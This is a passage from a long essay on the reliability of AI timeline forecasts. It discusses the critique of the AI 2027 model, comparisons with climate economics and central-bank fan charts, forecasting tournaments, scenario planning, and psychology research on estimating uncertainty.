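The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate when they will reach 1.5. Such a curve needs a ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early data. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and reported that moving it by 0.25 either way shifts the date by around half a year, which they considered small. titotal pointed out that 1.75 and 2.25 are both above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the resulting curve had already almost flattened out.

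Instead of the fitted curve, the code then used a range that each forecaster had entered by hand, which was September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The curve had given roughly early 2026 to early 2027. The write-up said those dates were probably a little too early, yet Jurkovic's range was earlier still. titotal at first wrote that the write-up omitted the hand-entered ranges, then found them in a table and apologised, but maintained that most readers would think the curve determined the result. thezvi sees nothing wrong with using a calculation to inform a judgement, but agrees that the write-up should have made this clear.

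The gaps were guesses too, and they differ widely between forecasters who followed the same method. Without the time-horizon step, Jurkovic's median estimates add up to about 17 months of progress at the 2024 pace, Lifland's to about 25, and those of the outside forecasters at FutureSearch to about 62.

### A graph from outside the model

A note in AI 2027 showed METR's data with a rising curve that did not come from the forecast's model. Project members kept sharing versions of the graph, and Kokotajlo used it to describe a new AI system's result as consistent with the forecast, while cautioning that it was too early to tell. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, rather than the model's 10%. The graph left out the two earliest systems, which fitted the curve badly, and its first version plotted the latest data point at 30 minutes, although METR's figure was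 15.

Lifland then plotted real runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the graph did not represent them. thezvi thought the graph still gave a rough idea of the forecast. That is enough for an illustration, but if new data match a curve that the model did not produce, the match is not evidence for the model.

The title *AI 2027* raises a similar problem. It gives the forecasters' most likely year instead of their medians, which are later, and a critic in *comments on ai 2027* finds this odd.

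### Two curves and eleven points

titotal's most general objection doesn't depend on any error. METR's dataset then had eleven points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the shortening-doublings curve with α at about 8.4%. The other also bends upwards, but gradually, and never becomes infinite. Over the period with data they are almost indistinguishable. By 2030 one has reached infinity and the other a few months.

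titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would reach the two forecasters' thresholds. titotal endorsed none of them.

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 curve with Jurkovic's central inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the faster 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
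| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

The choice among these rows is a source of structural uncertainty that sampling within a single row cannot reveal. The AI 2027 model mixed three kinds of curve, which is more than many forecasts do, but it gave 40–45% of the weight to one acceleration formula that is among the fastest.

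### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in detail, and they paid the $500 for the errors marked here as conceded.

| titotal's point | Their reply |
|---|---|
| The circulated graph did not come from the model | Conceded, with an apology |
| One argument for acceleration, that companies now release models sooner after training, points the other way | Conceded and withdrawn |
| The RE-Bench dates clash with the time-horizon trend | Conceded; perhaps RE-Bench should not be in the model |
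| Readers could not tell that judgement had overridden the RE-Bench fit, or that even the "exponential" case speeds up | Accepted as a failure of communication |
| A RE-Bench ceiling of 2.0 is a guess | Disputed: the ceiling that the data prefer is about 0.5, and known solutions already score 1.0 |
| The formula for acceleration is arbitrary | Partly accepted: fairly arbitrary, but more plausible than titotal's alternative |
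| The model has too many parts and too little data | Disputed: each important factor deserves a best guess |

They also maintained that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 remained a serious possibility. They argued that even someone sure the doublings would not shorten on their own should put the probability above 10% if they accepted the rest of the model. They initially wrote in their reply that the criticisms would not move their overall median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that they plausibly would.

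A year later, Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045, and have just as good a claim. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters find a trend whose continuation most of them accept. He still rejected titotal's view that such modelling has little value. But his concession means that a reader who trusts the 2027 date over a 2045 date is trusting his judgement about how skills accumulate, and the simulation adds little to that judgement.

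### Acting on a flawed model

thezvi thinks the critique strong on detail and wrong about the standard. A physicist wants a model validated before anyone relies on it, which is reasonable for landing on the moon. People deciding about careers, savings or laws cannot wait for that, and a probability with reasons attached helps them more than one without. titotal's advice was to prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong. But carrying on as before is also a plan, and it does badly if AI arrives soon.

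thezvi does accept titotal's central technical complaint, that the model should have carried more uncertainty almost everywhere, and adds that this makes earlier dates more likely as well as later ones. He still thinks the model good enough to be useful.

The two sides also differ over who should check forecasts. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that forecasts of AI catastrophe need formal peer review. thezvi replied that titotal's post was the peer review. But titotal had planned to ignore the forecast, and looked at the code only after it had reached millions of people. This kind of review goes to forecasts that become popular, and it comes after readers have formed their impressions.

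### The same argument in economics

Economists had this dispute before AI forecasters did. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck of MIT criticized integrated assessment models, which join a simple climate model to a simple economic one to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. He objected that modellers choose some inputs more or less freely, above all the discount rate, which sets how much future harm counts today. Largely because of that choice, William Nordhaus's work implied a cost of about $20 a ton or less and Nicholas Stern's more than $200. Pindyck also found that the formulas that turn warming into lost output had no basis in theory or data, particularly for large warming, and that the models were almost no help in assessing catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to worry. He concluded that the models create an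 illusion of knowledge.

As with α, modelers pick a convenient formula, tune it where there are observations, and then apply it where there are none.

Pindyck still used numbers in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), where he asked experts how likely various economic losses were, including a loss of at least a fifth of output, and how much emissions would have to fall to avoid the extreme ones. Simple arithmetic on their answers gave a social cost of carbon of $200 a ton or more, with wide variation between experts, and $80–100 after he trimmed outliers and kept only the most confident experts. On this view, a forecaster of AI should state a probability for the outcome and admit that it is an opinion, rather than build a simulation on other opinions.

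Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, has a different remedy. He would have analysts start with the weakest assumptions, report the interval that follows, and then show how each stronger assumption narrows it. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) he criticises analysts who reach exact conclusions by making assumptions they cannot support. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate, given without a range, that the American health-care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Another is a pair of studies of cocaine policy that reached firm but opposing conclusions because each relied on its own strong assumptions.

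His method is easy to apply to the worked example. Keep the threshold at ten work-years and add assumptions from the top row down:

| Assumption | Wait from March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Growth may stall; the first doubling takes at least 2.5 months and α is at most 10% | 21 months or more, with no upper limit |
| Growth does not slow, and the first doubling takes 2.5–9 months | 21 to 147 months |
| The first doubling takes 4.5 months | 37 to 73 months |
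| α is exactly 10% | 37 months |

Only the last row gives a single date, and it depends on the assumption with the least evidence. The intervals do not come with probabilities, so someone who must choose between preparing for 2027 and preparing for 2037 learns that both are possible but not how likely each is. This is a drawback of Manski's approach, and thezvi's objection about unavoidable decisions fully applies to it.

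Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take this criticism furthest. Their essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) argues that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity rest on personal judgement. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past events to count and no tested theory from which to calculate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can check how good anyone is at judging such rare events.

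The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors about rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.01% and a forecaster keeps giving 1%. That forecast is a hundred times too high, but the error adds less than 0.0001 per question to the expected score, so detecting it would take an enormous number of resolved questions.

They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, rather than rely on a number. They oppose using such figures to justify restrictions on AI development, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons it can defend. This advice resembles titotal's and has the same weakness, since a policy that suits every estimate may be too mild if the high estimates are right.

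### All models, or only untested ones?

None of these arguments is against modelling itself. The rain forecasters Murphy and Winkler studied also rely on models, and nobody accuses them of false precision, because they find out the next day whether they were right. titotal asks for a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data, and Pindyck complains that nothing supports the formulas he criticises, so a model with either kind of support would answer both objections. Peter Johnson favours publishing models like the one behind AI 2027, as long as the modellers put the assumptions that determine the answer first and show what happens when those assumptions change.

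The available data are a weak test of the choice of growth curve, which matters most for long-range forecasts. The first three doublings, from 15 minutes to two hours, take 13.5 months with steady doubling and 12.2 months with α = 0.1, a difference too small for METR's measurements to detect reliably. Ten doublings take 45 months with steady doubling and 29 with α = 0.1, but by then the faster curve has already reached Jurkovic's threshold. The choice of curve hardly affects forecasts a year ahead, so they are fairly safe from titotal's criticism. For the same reason, a year of accurate forecasts would be little evidence that the long-range date is right.

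This makes the objection strongest against dates many doublings away, which are the dates that attract attention. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about rare events applies less well to the arrival of an automated coder, a single event that most forecasters expect within decades. There are measurable steps toward it, so people can score forecasts of it, though slowly.

Because the code was public, titotal could find the fixed 10% and the unused RE-Bench curve, but an ordinary reader would not have learned from it that the forecast date depended on α. The fitted curve, the simulations and the circulated graph drew attention to the parts of the forecast that looked like measurement.

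## The case for scored questions or scenarios instead

titotal's six curves suggest how little the available data can do to justify trust in a long-range model. Some people would rather trust forecasters with a scored record on questions that have already come due. Others would give up looking for a single forecast, describe several possible futures, and choose plans that work tolerably well in all of them.

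### Tetlock's argument for keeping score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' probabilities for many years, argues that people judge forecasters by their credentials and confidence because they have little other evidence. Vague wording protects forecasters, since someone who warns that a war "could" break out can't be proved wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that the experts he studied often did worse than simple rules that extended past trends, and that the better-known experts tended to be less accurate.

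Tetlock's remedy is the forecasting tournament, in which many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers score them all. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran one from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, which won. Each year they picked out the best 2% and called them superforecasters. If they had mostly been lucky, these forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the following year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% remained superforecasters from one year to the next.

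On this view, a model is one of many aids for a forecaster with a track record. Neither published code nor a large number of equations is a reason to trust a model whose builders have no track record.

### Writing a question that resolves

A tournament needs questions with undisputed answers. A common test is whether a clairvoyant could answer a question without asking what it means. Sarma and colleagues propose as a warning sign that AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. As it stands, this fails the test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whose research, half of what, how much automation is "substantial", and by when.

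An invented version that could resolve might read:

> By 31 December 2028, will METR publish an estimate that AI agents completed more than half of the research tasks at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in any calendar quarter, with no human input between assigning a task and reviewing its result?

The fine print would define a research task, name a substitute source in case METR stops publishing, and specify who settles disputes. It would also specify whether to use the central estimate if METR gives a range that spans 50%. If no answer is possible, the organisers cancel the question without scoring it.

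Making a question this precise moves it away from what people care about. For example, the forecasting platform Metaculus has a long-running question on "weakly general AI", which requires a system to, among other things, pass a particular kind of Turing test and explore every room of an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Anyone can check whether a system has explored every room, but that isn't what a minister who asks about general AI has in mind.

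Scoring needs to account for when people forecast and which questions they answer. The IARPA tournament averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open, which rewarded people who reached the right answer early. A fair comparison requires everyone to answer the same questions, since a forecaster who answers only easy ones will score well.

### Linking near questions to distant ones

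Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 until 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tries to get around this by looking for near-term indicators whose outcome would change people's forecasts of a distant event. Forecasters estimate the probability that the indicator will occur, then forecast the distant event twice, once assuming the indicator occurs and once assuming it doesn't.

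Take as the distant event that AI does most of today's paid work by 2045, and as the indicator a "yes" to the METR question above. Suppose a forecaster gives the indicator a 25% chance. She puts the distant event at 50% if the indicator occurs and 10% if it does not. Her overall probability must then be the weighted average:

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

If she had earlier said 35%, she would have to change at least one of her numbers. This consistency check is useful even before any of the questions resolve.

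The same numbers give the indicator's value. With a forecast of 20%, her expected Brier score on the distant event is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Once she knows whether the indicator occurred, she will move to 50% or to 10%, and by her own lights her expected score falls by

0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.03

The indicator therefore reduces her expected error by about a fifth. The table compares it with two other indicators that are also consistent with an overall forecast of 20%.

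| Indicator | Chance that it occurs | Distant event if it occurs | Distant event if not | Expected fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The METR question | 25% | 50% | 10% | 0.03 |
| A dramatic but unlikely sign | 2% | 90% | 18.6% | 0.01 |
| A popular benchmark passes a round number | 50% | 22% | 18% | 0.0004 |

The dramatic sign would change her mind most, but it probably won't happen, and she would learn almost nothing from its absence. The benchmark question is easy to write and interests many people, but its answer would barely change her view of 2045.

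In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute's researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views of AI risk. Groups of eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, conditional on the answers to such questions. By a similar measure, the new questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The groups were small, and the comparison relies on the forecasters' own judgments.

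Another of the institute's studies, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), is less encouraging. It brought together people who were worried about an AI catastrophe this century and people who thought one very unlikely, and their forecasts differed by about 20 percentage points. The researchers expected one of the best short-term indicators they found to close that gap by about one point. If this is typical, a few years of well-chosen questions will leave most of the disagreement about the distant future unresolved.

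Sarma and colleagues want a different kind of conditional forecast, one that depends on a decision. They argue that an official can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular policy would change that chance, and they suggest asking how expected timelines would move under different investment or diplomatic choices. Such questions are more useful but easier to misread. A forecaster might put the chance of an AI disaster higher if governments sign a safety treaty, because governments would be more likely to sign one after a series of alarming accidents. The forecast could be higher with a treaty even if the treaty itself reduced the danger.

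### Whether a short-run record carries over

Most tournament questions close within a year or so, and many concern events with a long history, such as elections and border clashes. Superforecasters usually begin by asking how often similar things have happened, but AI that can replace human researchers has no precedent. In Tetlock's study of experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and he and Gardner accept that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. Superforecasters in the institute's own 2022 tournament also underestimated how fast AI would improve on several benchmarks.

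*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Tetlock and colleagues, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage. So short-run results are some guide to long-run accuracy. But both topics change slowly and rarely, and the finding may not hold for AI, where capability changes quickly.

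Indicators are the other answer, but the worked example shows their limits. The forecaster receives a score for her 25% in 2028. She has to wait until 2045 for a score on either her 50% or her 10%, and she will never receive one for the other, because the two assume opposite outcomes for the indicator. A good record on indicators is therefore evidence that she judges the pace of AI research well, but much weaker evidence that she knows how a given pace would affect paid work.

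Defenders of scoring can also reply that people who build long-range models have no long-range record either. That is true, so neither side has earned much trust in its dates for the 2040s. The case for scored forecasters is much stronger for the next two or three years, because those scores arrive in time to be useful.

### Plans that hold up in many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed the main alternative at RAND and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It addresses what they call deep uncertainty, in which the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. The usual procedure is to make a prediction and then choose the best plan for it. They argue that under deep uncertainty, each side will dispute the other's prediction.

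Robust decision making reverses the order by starting with a plan that somebody has proposed. Analysts run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. They search the results for combinations in which the plan fails badly, change the plan to protect against those, and repeat. The model may be as uncertain as the ones titotal criticised, but finding weaknesses in a plan doesn't require any single run to be right.

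Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency in southern California that was worried about climate change. Its existing plan did badly when rainfall dropped a lot, less of it soaked into the groundwater, and climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, all at the same time. The agency could watch for those conditions and prepare extra measures without first having to agree on a climate forecast.

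A plan is rarely the best one in every future, so analysts often compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's result and the result of the best plan for that future. They look for a plan whose regret stays small across all the futures considered.

### Scenarios for AI in 2030

The OECD published a set of scenarios that could serve as the futures in such an exercise. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) combined a literature review, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. They found too little evidence to rule out any of four broad outcomes, and deliberately gave them no probabilities.

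| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours, with errors that limit reliability | Detailed prompts, background information and checking |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Clearly scoped tasks and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take about a month | General direction and limits |
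| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, towards broad goals it can revise | Collaboration where necessary; robots still lag behind people in most roles |

The experts consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of AI progress. Each scenario has two variations, such as one in which capable AI cannot operate robots.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives much the same range, with progress plausibly slowing or levelling off by 2030, continuing at its current rate, or accelerating dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Members of that report's writing team advised Hobbs and colleagues, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* describes five futures, from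 "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". These also differ in how widely people adopt AI, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate, so two futures with equally capable AI can look quite different.

Scenarios go out of date much as forecasts do. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and their "stalls" scenario keeps AI at roughly its level at that time. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably, so for software work at least, the lower end of their range looks too low.

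Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of artificial general intelligence to structure scenarios. They want governments to prepare for rapid AI progress the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, which they plan for without first agreeing on its probability because it is plausible and would be serious. A plan would name the observations that should trigger a reassessment. For example, if AI completes software projects that take several weeks, officials should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. When governments act would depend on the policy. They would fund innovation whatever they believed about timelines, base safety measures on what AI can do, and adjust help for workers to the job losses they observe.

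Scored questions are also useful for plans with triggers. A trigger has to be as precise as a tournament question, or officials will argue about whether it has occurred. Forecasters can put a probability on the trigger in advance, which shows how soon the plan's second stage might be needed.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

Central banks have faced the choice between probabilities and scenarios for longer than AI forecasters have. In the 1990s, the Bank of England pioneered the fan chart, which shows a forecast, such as one for inflation, as a central band with paler bands spreading out on either side for less likely outcomes. After inflation rose far above its forecasts in 2022, the Bank commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods, and published his findings in April 2024.

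Bernanke explained that the Bank based the width of the fan on its forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020. He thought this a defensible first step, though it ignores changes in the economy. The committee that sets interest rates then widened or narrowed the fan, and tilted it up or down, to reflect its view of the risks. Bernanke found little or no data or analysis behind these adjustments and concluded that they "convey a false sense of precision". The adjustments also ignored the links between charts, although a change in the risks to inflation ought to change the risks to unemployment. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty.

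Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts and instead publish its record of past forecast errors, an analysis of the recent ones, a written description of the risks, and alternative scenarios where useful.

The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations in principle but left open whether scenarios could serve the same purpose as fan charts. Eighteen months later, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) explained that the Bank would keep the charts for the time being but base them on past forecast errors alone. The committee would describe the balance of risks in words, and the Bank would publish scenarios alongside the central forecast where appropriate.

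This compromise kept the part of the chart that was based on data. Millard (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, reaches a similar conclusion using forecasts from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research. He finds fan charts built from past errors useful and thinks surveys of uncertainty can help set their width, but knows of no convincing way to decide how far to tilt them.

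Central banks can draw fan charts from decades of forecast errors, but forecasters of an automated coder have almost no such record, so their ranges depend mainly on the kind of judgement that Bernanke criticised. His criticism would apply to the width of their ranges as well as the skew.

In April 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank of England went further and published no central forecast. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios instead. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in A and B, and at more than 6% in C, which had a larger energy shock and stronger effects on wages and prices. Simple policy rules gave a much higher interest rate in C, but on the assumption that everyone knew which scenario was coming. The committee had to weigh the harm of doing too little against the harm of doing too much, and voted 8–1 to leave the rate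 at 3.75%.

Three months later, the July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brought back the central forecast, alongside a milder and an adverse scenario. The committee described the risks to inflation as tilted upwards.

### Weighing scenarios without probabilities

In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, argued that scenarios cannot supply a probability distribution and still depend on a central forecast, because each is a departure from it. Leaving out the fan chart does not remove the uncertainty, and may suggest more precision than the Bank has. He added that readers may take the middle one of three scenarios for the likely one. The April scenarios changed both the energy shock and the response of wages and prices, so Taylor had to plot all nine combinations to separate their effects.

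A planner with four AI scenarios has the same difficulty. Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on its capacity to test AI systems and respond to accidents. The invented figures below give each plan's total cost in billions of pounds, including the harm it fails to prevent.

| Plan | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
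| Build everything now | 8 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Build a core now and expand on a trigger | 2 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 4 |

The staged plan is not the cheapest in any scenario, but its regret is at most £4 billion. An official who is almost sure that progress will stall would still prefer to wait, and she cannot use the scenarios to check whether she is right.

Lempert and his colleagues would reply that probabilities can come in at the end, when it is clear which ones matter. In the case most favourable to waiting, where progress either stalls or accelerates, waiting is cheaper than the staged plan only if the chance of acceleration is below 11%. Building everything now is cheaper than the staged plan only if that chance is above 60%. The official doesn't need to know whether the chance is 20% or 50%, because the staged plan is best at both. People who disagree about AI timelines by decades may still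 agree that the chance is between 11% and 60%, and so can agree on the plan.

The reply works only when the thresholds fall outside the range of serious disagreement. Otherwise, the planner still has to judge the probabilities. Choosing the scenarios also involves judging how likely they are. If the government had left out "continues" and "accelerates" as too far-fetched, waiting would have had no regret. Adding a still more extreme scenario could make even the staged plan look reckless.

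Taylor suggests publishing rough probabilities with the scenarios, which would give planners something to weigh. Bank staff already had some of the information needed, having put scenario C's energy prices at about the 95th percentile of what options markets implied. Probabilities would also make it possible to score a set of scenarios that runs from a plateau to superhuman AI, which could otherwise hardly turn out to be wrong. If a government gave the four OECD outcomes 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% today, with a clear rule for telling them apart, anyone could calculate its Brier score in 2030.

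## Does writing out assumptions make forecasters more accurate?

Psychologists have tested several practices related to writing out assumptions, including breaking an estimate into parts, spreading probability over every possible answer, and explaining one's reasoning to others. Most of their participants answered general-knowledge questions or forecast events a few days to a few months away, so the results are limited evidence about forecasts of AI decades ahead.

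### Breaking an estimate into parts

Cotra's calculation and the AI Futures Model both split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested a simple version of this method, multiplying the parts together to get the answer. For example, someone estimating how many pairs of shoes a country buys might multiply its population by the average number of pairs each person buys.

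They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned some to estimate ten quantities directly and others to estimate them from their parts. The table shows the typical factor by which the answers were off. A factor of 2 means that a typical answer was twice or half the true value.

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
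|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown a year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
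| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Estimating a number from its parts was more accurate for five of the six large numbers and less accurate for three of the four small ones. The paper's 20-fold gain on the large numbers comes from subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them instead gives a typical gain of about fourfold, and only three of the five gains were statistically significant.

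MacGregor and Armstrong think that people have little feel for numbers in the millions and do better with parts of a familiar size. Breaking an estimate into parts fails when the parts are no easier to estimate than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer, and the errors in the parts were not independent, so multiplying compounded them. The paper advises forecasters to use parts only when people agree more closely about them than about the whole.

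Estimating in parts also made people slightly less overconfident. Those who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. Those who estimated in parts expected 33%, but 9% did.

These were facts from almanacs, and participants got no feedback, so the experiment didn't test forecasting directly. But its findings about when decomposition helps are useful for judging models that forecast AI progress. The computation needed to train a human-level system is an enormous, unfamiliar number, the kind that benefits from decomposition. The arrival date is a more familiar quantity, and most people's estimates range from a few years to a few decades away. Converting the computation estimate into a date shrinks errors in that estimate, because the date depends on the logarithm of the computation required, but it doesn't shrink errors in the assumed growth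 rate in the same way.

It's also unclear whether the parts of AI forecasting models are easier to estimate than the final forecast. With steady doubling, Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the threshold for a superhuman coder makes a difference of 28 months, slightly more than the roughly two-year gap between their final medians.

### Asking for the whole distribution

The ranges people give for uncertain quantities are usually too narrow. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all the possible answers into intervals and had people give each interval a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They then compared the 90% ranges calculated from these answers with the 90% ranges people gave directly.

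| What people estimated | People | Direct ranges that held the answer | Calculated ranges that held the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's high temperature a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which presidents first won election | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The calculated ranges did better because they were wider. In the first experiment the average width rose from 24°F to 32°F, and in the third it doubled from 18 years to 36. The midpoints were no closer to the truth. People who had used the new format for eight presidents then gave wider direct ranges for the next eight, about 21 years instead of 16. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that the format had changed how people think.

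Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people faced with a row of boxes may put a little probability in each one, even for outcomes they think impossible, which would widen the range without making them any less confident. To test this, they ran ten preregistered studies in which people made a best guess, some of them also filled in the boxes, and everyone answered the same questions about confidence in the guess.

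In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. On average they gave their predictions a 60% chance of landing within five points of the result, and 38% did. Fans who filled in the boxes stated a chance about four percentage points higher than fans who gave only a best guess. Across the studies with such a comparison group, filling in the boxes usually increased confidence a little and never significantly reduced it. Hu and Simmons think people see that most of the probability they assigned is close to their guess and take this as support for it. In two later studies, over 60% of those who first marked the outcomes they considered possible then gave some probability to outcomes they had left unmarked. The wider ranges reappeared in most of the studies that measured them, but the carry-over to ranges that people later stated directly did not.

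The two findings are compatible. A forecaster who fills in a probability for every year will probably publish a range that contains the truth more often, and may also become more attached to her central estimate. Her reason for widening the range doesn't affect its score, but it does affect how far readers can trust the width, because part of the width then depends on how the form divides up the years. In Haran and colleagues' second experiment, people who had twenty intervals gave narrower ranges than people who had ten. A form asking when an automated coder will arrive might end with "after 2040" or continue to 2100 and "never", and that choice could change how much probability forecasters put on a late arrival.

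Neither team gave people feedback, tested experts or looked more than about a month ahead. Hu and Simmons also found that the effect on confidence shrank over successive predictions, so people who forecast regularly may react differently.

### Training and teams

The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Mellers's team in the IARPA tournament, ran experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when forecasters answered 199 questions about world events. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the forecasters saw their scores.

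In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to take one of two 45-minute courses or no course. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team. One course taught scenario thinking, including how to imagine more possible futures and draw decision trees. The other taught probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Both courses improved accuracy, and the probability course improved it more.

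The table gives scores from the second year, for questions open at least a month. It uses the original Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the version defined earlier, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
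| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters, in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

How close a question was to closing affected accuracy more than training did. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. The project selected superforecasters for past accuracy rather than assigning them at random, so their results also reflect talent and effort. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with about 1.6 for ordinary team members.

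The project kept training forecasters for two more years and compared them with untrained ones each year. A course of under an hour improved scores by 6% to 12% each year. Among people who answered more than 30 questions in the first year, scenario training worked as well as probability training. Scenario training is closer to writing out assumptions, since it taught people to question their assumptions and identify the main causes.

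In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the taught principles they had used. Forecasts that cited comparison with similar past events tended to score better, but this principle is hard to apply to AI, which lacks close precedents.

Results from forecasting teams give some support to the idea that sharing one's reasoning improves it. Team members shared news, criticised one another's reasons, and forecast more accurately than people who could see only other people's numerical forecasts. Members who commented more were also more accurate. But teams also got extra training and encouragement, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of explaining one's reasoning. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's overall success to finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, grouping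 the best together, and combining forecasts with algorithms.

This is the strongest evidence that people can learn to forecast better, but the forecasters had scores to learn from, and their questions resolved within months. A forecast for 2040 takes much longer to resolve. Even on these short-term questions, early forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made near a question's close.

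### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

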